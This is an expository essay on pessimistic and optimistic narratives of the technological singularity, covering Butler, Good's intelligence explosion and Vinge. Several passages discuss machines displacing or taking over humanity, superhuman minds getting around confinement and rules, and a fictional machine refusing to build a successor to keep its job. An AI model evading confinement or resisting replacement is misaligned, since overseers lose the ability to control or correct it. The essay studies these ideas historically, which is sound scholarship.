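# Pessimistic and optimistic narratives of the technological singularity

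## What the singularity means and how its narratives differ

The technological singularity is the predicted point when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human affairs as we know them end. The prediction depends on a superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Most writers expect it to be a machine, though some expect an enhanced person or a network of people and computers. Muehlhauser (2012) measures intelligence by an agent's capacity to get what it prefers, efficiently and across many domains, a measure that applies to machines as well as people. Writers on the singularity rarely use the word to mean an IQ score.

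Writers who accept the prediction disagree about what happens to people once machines surpass them. In displacement narratives, machines push humanity aside, rule it or destroy it. In transition narratives, people go through the singularity themselves by merging with machines, moving their minds into computers or living far longer than anyone does now.

### Where the word comes from

The usual source for the term "singularity" is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of game theory and electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

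This is weak evidence for a founding prophecy. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, put no quotation marks around the sentence and did not say which of the two men used the word. Just before that sentence, he reported von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that people's interests might move elsewhere. The passage does not mention thinking machines. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

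Later accounts read more into the remark. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* credits him with the concept. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did most to give the word its present use, was more careful, observing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would face only a glut of technical riches that they could never properly absorb. If Vinge read the remark correctly, Ulam and von Neumann were discussing a different event from the one most later writers have in mind.

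The word "singularity" is borrowed from mathematics and physics, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained it by analogy to both. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know, as with a black hole. Critics have sometimes taken the mathematical analogy literally and dismissed the idea because no physical quantity grows to infinity. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought they had misunderstood it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

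Some growth models do produce an infinity, however, and they make clear what separates fast growth from a singularity in the strict sense. Let X be the stock of knowledge and suppose that it grows according to

X′(t) = g X(t)^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential: X doubles at regular intervals for ever and is finite at every date. When φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and X reaches infinity at a definite moment. Take g as 0.02 a year and start X at 1. With φ at 1, knowledge stands at about 2.7 after fifty years. With φ at 2, it reaches 2 after twenty-five years, 10 after forty-five, and infinity at year fifty. Some economists reject the second kind of model for this reason. Sandberg replied that it may still describe growth well for a time, and that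 the infinity marks the place where some factor outside the model must take over.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Singularity writers mean different things by the term, and most do not argue from an equation. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the institute, distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

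The school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technology helps to make more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. In its strong form, the school holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions, including artificial intelligence, with fair precision. The school's best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns states that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. The school's view does not require a theory of superhuman minds. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become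 "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Yudkowsky's second school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The school holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for about a hundred thousand years, and that technology that improves on human intelligence would make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a superhuman mind could foresee what a superhuman mind would do, just as only someone who plays chess as well as the computer Deep Blue could know where it will move. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the school's advocate.

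This meaning does not require acceleration. One model that Sandberg reviewed, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, holds human intelligence constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level. The machines eventually pass humans even though their rate of improvement never changes. Onlookers may still find this sudden, because people notice differences near the human level far better than differences well below it.

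The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's name for a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence speeds up its own improvement. The strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in total before the process dies out, while at 1.1 the series grows until it meets a physical limit. The growth need not be smooth, so someone who believes in the explosion may have no confidence in forecasts that give dates.

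Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. Such a prediction would be impossible under the strong event-horizon thesis. It also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace after minds running at the speed of transistors have taken over the research.

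Eden is more conciliatory. He finds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That is probably fair for the writers he considers, who mostly hold the core claims. But he also describes a critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, yet denies that its arrival would matter more than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

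The ambiguity has practical effects now that heads of AI companies use the word to describe the present. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objecting that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), Clark said the most important implication was that science as a whole would speed up. Clark and Yampolskiy could both be right if Clark means accelerating change and Yampolskiy means an intelligence explosion. The event-horizon sense adds a complication because, as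 the philosopher Nick Bostrom is quoted as saying in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, someone falling into a black hole crosses the horizon while everything still looks the same.

### What might happen to people

None of the three meanings settles the fate of humanity. For that, writers draw on a further set of ideas.

Machine succession is the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant intelligent beings, whether a writer fears or welcomes it. Sandberg lists a related meaning of "singularity", a shift in which "posthuman or artificial intelligences" succeed humanity. Most of the dispute over whether humans would be displaced or go through a transition is about which of these two would succeed them, since a posthuman successor might be one of us.

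Intelligence amplification, Vinge's term, means enhancing people and their networks until they reach superhuman intelligence, without building a separate machine mind. Uploading goes further by copying or gradually transferring the working organisation of a brain into a computer, in the hope that the person continues there. This hope depends on pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of information or process and could survive a change in the matter that carries it.

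Life extension means slowing, stopping or reversing ageing so that people live well beyond present lifespans. Its most ambitious target is longevity escape velocity, the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for every year that passes. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Someone can expect a singularity without supporting transhumanism, and vice versa.

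### Prediction and valuation

The labels "optimist" and "pessimist", which people often apply to singularity writers, conflate what a writer predicts with how the writer values it. Fisher and Severini similarly insist on asking whether AI will transform society at all before asking whether the transformation will help or harm. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributes the gap between techno-utopians and techno-pessimists to disposition and mood, and who explained his own worry by saying he was "mildly depressed". If Hinton is even partly right, two people can expect the same future and feel differently about it.

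Eden shows how easily prediction and valuation fuse. He divides singularity scenarios into one in which artificial minds surpass us, which he calls often dystopian, and one in which enhanced humans do, which he calls usually utopian. Those hedges are accurate, but a few lines later he describes the pair as one of the greatest threats to human existence and humanity's most magnificent transcendence. By then the kind of successor has decided the verdict, and two of the four possible combinations have dropped out of sight:

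- Machines replace humans, and the writer welcomes it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought it fitting that they should inherit the future.
- Machines replace humans, and the writer dreads it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that new technologies, robotics among them, could make humans an endangered species.
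- Humans are part of the change, and the writer welcomes it. Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the 2040s.
- Humans are part of the change, and the writer dreads it. The nearest example is Mike Gannis, a friend whose view Vinge paraphrased in his 2005 talk. People carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, Gannis argued, and a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive than a human turned into a god.

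The last entry has little support because it rests on a lecture slide giving an argument by Vinge's friend Gannis. The slide jokes that Gannis would trust only himself to go first, though Vinge did accept the danger as real. The argument concerns what amplified people might do to everyone else, so for those left behind it is close to a displacement narrative in which humans do the harm.

Whether a story describes replacement or transition also depends on the reader's view of personal identity. A reader who rejects pattern identity will say that an upload is a new being with a dead person's memories, and will see machines replacing humans in a story that its author presents as survival. A single writer may also judge the singularity differently depending on its speed. Vinge found many reasons for hope in a "soft takeoff" lasting years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a "hard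 takeoff" completed in perhaps less than a hundred hours.

A common story about this literature is that early writers feared machines would displace us, while later ones, above all Kurzweil, promised that we would join the machines and stop dying of old age. This story makes one claim about what writers predicted and another about how they felt about it, and either could be true without the other. An early writer who looked forward to the machines, or a later one who came to fear them, would be evidence against the story.

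## Samuel Butler and I. J. Good: machine successors before the word was used

Samuel Butler and I. J. Good each made both a hopeful and a fearful case about machines succeeding humans. Butler (1835–1902), an English novelist, wrote about machine succession soon after Darwin published his theory of evolution. Good, a statistician, described the intelligence explosion a century later.

### Butler's case for machine successors

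Butler moved to New Zealand in 1859 and read *The Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". He applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The argument has five steps:

1. Machines descend from simpler machines. Butler traced them all back to the lever, and took the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* as a measure of how far they had come.
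2. They develop much faster than animals and plants do.
3. Usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. People go on making the kinds that serve them and drop the others, so watches, for example, might one day drive clocks to extinction.
4. Engineers keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves. Butler expected self-regulation to become for machines what intellect has been for humans.
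5. If this goes on for long enough, humans will become the inferior race.

Butler's argument depends mostly on its third step, which does not obviously lead to his conclusion. A shepherd who breeds dogs for usefulness gets more obedient dogs. If people select machines in the same way, they should get better servants, so Butler needed a reason to expect masters. The reason he gave was human dependence on machines. People find useful machines hard to give up, and he saw more people every day tending machines like slaves or spending their whole lives improving them.

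Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, avoided the difficulty at about the same time. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing on machines that reproduce and evolve, describes a paper of about 1867 in which Marshall imagined a learning machine that could make others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run the longest. Marshall's machines have no human breeder, so nothing in the process keeps them useful to people.

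Butler expected life under the machines to be comfortable. The machines would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, and people would look up to them. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better in domestication than in their present wild state. The machines would have good reason to treat people kindly, because they would need them for food, repairs and building their young. Butler asked his readers to imagine Great Britain cut off from trade and without a single animal. He thought the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would fare as badly or worse without humans.

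Butler recognised that this comfort would last only as long as machines depended on humans. Machinery already helped to make machinery, and he joked that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". People's self-interest therefore leads them towards the one development that would free machines from needing them. After describing a gentle servitude, Butler ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. In his view, anyone who objected that this was impossible proved that the servitude had already begun.

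### Machines as limbs

Two years later, Butler argued against his earlier position in *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "drunken night thoughts"), which The Press printed on 29 July 1865. He wrote that "a previous correspondent of this paper", whom he did not identify as himself, had been mistaken to treat machines as creatures and to expect their triumph over mankind.

The new argument starts from the idea that humans can add limbs to themselves on purpose, while other animals' limbs change through accidents over millions of years. An ape that carried a stick had in effect a longer arm, and Butler supposed that the habit gradually taught its descendants to walk upright. The stick then served as a weapon and as a lever. As people handled more things their minds grew, and they invented more things to handle. Butler thought that bees have a high civilisation but hardly change because they are "poorly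 off for hands".

On this view a machine is an organ of the human body. A notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Natural selection still operates, but it acts on people together with their equipment, and each generation inherits the useful machines of the last. Some of Butler's support for this view is worthless, particularly his contemptuous remarks about Chinese civilisation and Aboriginal Australians, for which he gave no evidence.

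Butler also reasoned that if tools are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor. A rich man could travel from New Zealand to England whenever he liked, while a poor man's legs kept him near home. Butler concluded that the main varieties of humankind were the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He admitted that the claim was open to question and that a more highly organised man need not be a better one. The same difficulty arises in any narrative where people go through the singularity by adding machinery to themselves, because those who can afford the machinery may go first, or alone.

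The letter and its reply draw on much the same facts but disagree about what counts as an individual. Humans are breeding a rival if a steam engine is a creature, but they are extending their own bodies if it is part of the person who uses it. Darwin's theory does not settle which view is right, though Butler's remarks on reproduction suggest a test, since a limb cannot outlive its owner or produce offspring without him. By that test, every machine in 1865 was a limb, but a machine that could maintain and copy itself would not be one.

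### The machines in *Erewhon*

Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. Its chapters on "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by one of the country's writers, strengthen the weakest part of his 1863 argument.

One weak point in Butler's argument was that steam engines do not breed. According to Taylor and Dorin, he answered that machines reproduce collectively. He compared a complicated machine to a city or a society, since many specialised machines contribute to making it. Flowers reproduce with the help of bees, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody denies that flowers and ants reproduce. Butler also suggested that nearly all machines were systematically produced by other machines.

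A sceptic in the novel raises another objection, that an engine has strength but no will of its own. The treatise puts humans on the same footing as engines by replying that they have no will of their own either, because a person's actions result from all the forces that have acted on him before and since birth.

Butler also improved his account of how servants could become masters. The machines, he wrote, had "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Taylor and Dorin read this as describing machines as parasites that evolve at the expense of the people who design them. Machines need not want anything for this to happen, because manufacturers improve them for profit, customers buy them for convenience, and together they may create a dependence that nobody chose.

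The view of machines as limbs also appears in *Erewhon*, where it has become gloomier. The writer in the novel who regards umbrellas and other tools as external limbs fears that they will relieve people of the pressure to be strong. Weaker people would then pass their weakness on to their descendants, until the body became "purely rudimentary" and a man was nothing but soul and mechanism. The reasoning depends on nineteenth-century assumptions about heredity and "inferior physique" that deserve little trust. Still, it is an early case of a writer accepting that humans would merge with their machines and dreading the result, a combination few later authors have defended.

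It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. In his prefaces to *Erewhon* he denied that the machine chapters mocked Darwin, whom he greatly admired. He called them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. That description suggests he did not seriously expect machines to rule. He was more favourable to the idea of machines as limbs. In the 1901 preface he recalled a second newspaper article, almost certainly *Lucubratio Ebria*, which had treated machines "from a different point of view" and had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*. He still thought that theory sound.

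By Butler's own account, a London paper published an enlarged version of his 1863 letter on 1 July 1865, four weeks before the Christchurch paper printed his reply to the letter. He therefore did not simply change his mind between 1863 and 1865.

### Wright, Campbell and Bernal

Writers between the world wars continued both of Butler's lines of thought, and Taylor and Dorin summarise three of these writers. S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929) takes up the idea of machine successors but removes Butler's safeguard, the machines' need for people to service them. Wright's machines reproduce, design their own offspring and take over as the inevitable next stage of evolution.

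John W. Campbell portrayed machine succession more happily in *The Last Evolution* (1932). Humans and intelligent machines live together in peace, with human creativity complementing machine logic, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a superintelligent machine to resist them, which leads to still more sophisticated machines. The last of these defeats the invaders but is the only survivor on Earth. The last two humans console themselves that the machines are "the children of men" and will go on. In outline, the story describes an intelligence explosion followed by a welcome succession, more than thirty years before Good's best-known paper. In 1935 Campbell published a much less cheerful story, *The Machine*, about a machine that designs better versions of itself. It looks after a people so well that they lose their intelligence and worship it, and it then leaves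 the planet for their own good.

The physicist J. D. Bernal, a pioneer in the study of crystal structures, developed the idea of machines as limbs. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he expected people to replace more and more of the body with artificial parts and to live in self-maintaining globes in space, each about ten miles across and housing twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and thought that mechanical man, though apparently a break with evolution, continued it. He expected artificial life to remain an aid to human activity, with people letting it evolve freely only in experiments. The book gives a full transition narrative, but Bernal was not sure that everyone would accept the change. He wrote of the "distaste and hatred" that mechanisation had already aroused, and thought humanity might divide in two, with one branch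 following technology and the other a natural life.

Taylor and Dorin found that the most prominent theme in the works they reviewed was the fear that machines would displace humankind as the dominant intelligent species. Several writers, including Butler, Campbell and Bernal, also imagined people and machines cooperating, but none was fully convinced by the idea. All of them, with the possible exception of Marshall, discussed less desirable outcomes elsewhere in their work. The survey therefore partly supports the common story, since fear predominated in the early literature but most of the hopeful writers shared it.

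Taylor and Dorin based this finding on judgement rather than a count. They searched mainly in English and chose works about machines that reproduce and evolve, a subject that readily raises the question of whether humans or machines will prevail. They acknowledge a possible dystopian bias in works written mostly by young white men. They also noted that these writers said little about control and that most thought the process inevitable. Only Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, engaged seriously with the idea that humans might govern the machines' reproduction. In the play, the besieged humans can bargain only with the written formula for making more robots.

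### Good's argument of 1965

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, where he was one of the main users of the early electronic computer Colossus. He described an "explosion" of machine design in a lecture at IBM dated 2 June 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. A perceptron is an early kind of artificial neural network, a computing system loosely modelled on the brain. Good argued that once a machine could design a better one, people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. He said that whether this led to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

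The famous version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, his name for a superintelligence in machine form, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could presumably design something better than itself, though Good left this step implicit. The improved machine could then do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that, on one condition, people would never need to invent anything again.

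Good's argument was conditional on someone building such a machine, so he also had to show that someone might. On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He considered it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

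That forecast failed, but Good's design has held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with many units working in parallel, that would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does and handle ordinary language easily. Until then, he thought the best intellectual work might come from people and machines working very closely together.

Good also addressed an objection about motive. He had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by adding new equipment until nobody would recognise it, so even a selfish machine might take part in the intelligence explosion.

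### Whether better designers guarantee ever larger gains

Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". Each machine might design a better one, but each improvement might be only half as large as the last, for example ten points on some scale of ability, then five, then two and a half. Both of Good's premises would hold, yet the total gain would never reach twenty points.

The unstated step also has a gap. Good compared his machine with "any man", but a large organisation would have to build the first one. A machine might be a far better designer than any living engineer and still be less capable than the thousands of people who built it. Running many copies would make up the difference, but Good expected the price of even one to be "exceedingly high".

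Economists have a general reason to expect shrinking gains. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains that a complex device may have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one usually improves the whole only slightly. If engineers keep improving the same part by equal steps, each step does less for the device. The same may be true of research. If a project takes ten months of thinking and ten months of building and testing, a mind that thinks twice as fast cuts the total from twenty months to fifteen. Doubling the speed again saves only two and a half months, and faster thinking can never bring the total below ten. Good himself expected the design of his machine to combine theory with experiments, which take time.

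If X in the growth equation X′(t) = g X(t)^φ now stands for machine intelligence, diminishing returns can push φ below 1, which makes growth slower than exponential. With φ at 0.5, g at 0.02 a year and X starting at 1, the machines keep improving themselves, but each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last. The first takes about 41 years, the second about 59 and the third about 83.

Defenders of Good can reply that past returns on technological research came from human researchers whose brains stayed much the same. A machine that improves itself would also improve the researcher, and it could work on whichever part was holding back the rest. Diminishing returns on one part do not rule out sudden change in the whole, and the *IEEE Spectrum* article itself argues that another singularity may be "just around the corner".

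In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated Good's argument more exactly, as one about growth rates when a mind reinvests its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He called the subject an open problem, which seems right, since the reply shows that an explosion is possible, while Good claimed that it was certain. Deciding the matter requires evidence about actual returns, including the figures on AI speeding up AI research that became available in 2026.

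Even if the returns turned out to be poor and no explosion followed, Good's prediction about people could still come true. He defined his machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual task, and it meets that definition before it has designed anything. One such machine, or a few thousand copies of it, could make human inventors unnecessary without any further improvement. The danger of displacement is therefore present from the start, and the explosion affects how far and how fast the machines pull ahead.

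### What quotations of Good leave out

Writers on the singularity often quote Good's central paragraph, but many leave out its condition about control. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ends the quotation where Good says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention "that man need ever make", omitting his requirement that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The omission is odd because the institute's main concern is the control of such machines. Vernor Vinge also quoted Good in 1993, and wrote that "some of the implications of superhuman intelligence" were recognised in the 1960s.

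Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, points out that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine. The machine would have to tell them. But people could rely on its advice only if it were already docile, so they would need some control before they asked for instructions. In 1959 Good had emphasized giving machines the right aim beforehand, which is more demanding but avoids this circularity.

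Quotations also tend to omit the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good named no particular danger in his introduction. Barrat takes him to have meant the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and Good later connected the words with the Cold War. A reader who sees only the central paragraph learns neither that Good thought humanity needed the machine soon in order to survive nor that he saw a need to keep it under control.

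### The value of an ultraintelligent machine

Good expected intelligent machines to bring large benefits but also problems. In a 1962 essay, which Barrat quotes, he suggested that the machines could give useful political and economic advice, and that they would have to because of the problems they would cause. Eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and efficient low-grade robots designed by the main machines would lead to unemployment.

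In his 1965 paper, Good suggested that ultraintelligent machines might solve the social problems they created, along with others caused by "microbes and men". He also conceded that the human race might become redundant. He asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical artificial neurons, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He thought people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He knew this might sound fanciful but insisted that the questions were "very real and urgent".

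Good based his valuation of an ultraintelligent machine on an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He called this amount a "keynes". He thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a million keyneses, or a "megakeynes" (100,000 trillion pounds), because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a human being might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or a hundred million pounds.

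The unit is humorous, but the calculation is serious. On these figures, a project costing a thousandth of a keynes would pay for itself with one chance in a billion of gaining a megakeynes, so almost any research programme with some hope of success would be worth its cost. But Good also wrote that, although the machine's value must be enormous, "the sign is uncertain". If the machine might equally well destroy a megakeynes, the decision depends mainly on whether the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, and the cost of construction hardly matters. Good gave no odds for either outcome.

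### From survival to extinction

Late in life Good seems to have decided that machine successors would be bad for humanity. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, Good submitted one, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Good's assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

The biography, written in the third person, describes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as Good's words during the Cold War and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that we were lemmings.

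Good did not explain the mechanism in the lines Barrat quotes, but it is easy to reconstruct. A government that considers the machine dangerous may still build it for fear that a rival will do so first, and the rival may reason the same way. Each then has a motive to hurry, even if both would prefer that nobody built it. Good had also written in 1965 that survival depends on building the machine early, which gives any country that believes him another reason to race. Butler had similarly argued in 1863 that people who could not get rid of their machines had already lost their freedom to them.

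The evidence for the change of mind is good but thin. We know of the note from Barrat's report, and it suited the book he was writing to warn readers about superintelligence. However, he quotes the note directly and says how he obtained it. His chronology is less reliable. He traces the idea of the intelligence explosion to talks Good gave two years after IBM asked him to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, but the IBM lecture that mentions an "explosion" dates from 1959. Good himself only "suspects" that the word should change, and the tone of the biography is playful.

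Barrat calls the 1998 note a U-turn and says he had always grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil. Good's 1959 lecture makes the turn look less sharp. Good had considered extermination a possible outcome from the beginning, and Muehlhauser cites that lecture as an early statement of the need for machines with human-friendly goals. By 1998 Good had become less confident that people would keep the machines under control, but the note, as Barrat quotes it, does not withdraw his argument for an explosion.

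As far as the record shows, Good did not revise the published sentence. Virginia Tech, where he had taught since 1967, reissued his introduction as a technical report in March 2005, and it still contained the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Reprints normally keep the original wording, so this is weak evidence about what he believed by then.

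## Vernor Vinge: the end of the human era

Good wrote mainly about what an ultraintelligent machine could do for people. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought such a machine would end the period in which people are the most capable beings on Earth.

Vinge came to the idea partly through his fiction. The entry *Singularity* in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his essays, he called the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

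Vinge predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed that science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. A novelist can describe a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but cannot write down the ideas of a character who thinks better than any human. In this passage, Vinge predicted that the world would become impossible to understand, but not what would happen to people.

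### Four routes and a window of dates

Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. His abstract predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He saw four ways in which it might happen:

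- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

The number of routes added to Vinge's confidence, since one might succeed where another failed. By his own account, however, the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would block most of the routes.

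The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Those dates depend heavily on guesses about the brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the first gap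 would take about fifteen years, until 2007, and closing the second about fifty, until 2042.

Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On that premise, they were least likely to arrive in the early years of the period he predicted.

Vinge quoted Good's argument about machines designing better machines to explain what would happen next, and added his own about speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. Humans can test a plan in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a machine that ran such mental tests at much higher speed would outpace humans by as much as humans outpace the lower animals.

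Vinge thought Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of this idea. Such a machine, he argued, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The human era ends, in this sense, when humans lose their dominant position. Vinge discussed separately whether anyone would die.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the research only ensures that someone else makes those advances first. He thought progress would continue even if all governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear of it".

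This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is weaker against an agreement among all the countries able to do the work, because each would give up the advantage only for as long as the others did. To rule out such an agreement, Vinge needed to show that governments could not check one another's compliance or would cheat anyway, but he argued for neither. He also doubted that people could make minds far more capable than their own safe by confining them or giving them rules, because such a mind would get around its confinement and competitors would gain by leaving out the rules.

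Vinge did leave people some influence. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people could choose the starting conditions, though they might not know which push was the right one. Five years later he described the conditions he feared most. Two states each have a military programme to build a superintelligence, and both believe that whoever succeeds first wins for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology and, in the final hours, take very big chances. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". In his account, competition makes the singularity both certain and more dangerous. Good reached a similar conclusion that year, writing that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

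Vinge distrusted his own attraction to the idea that the singularity was inevitable. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that it was both good and nearly certain, Vinge wrote that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" But he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that simply runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a different and greater kind of mind. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would teach it anything a human would call insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through those thousand years in about nine hours, presumably gaining a lot of experience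 but no such insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

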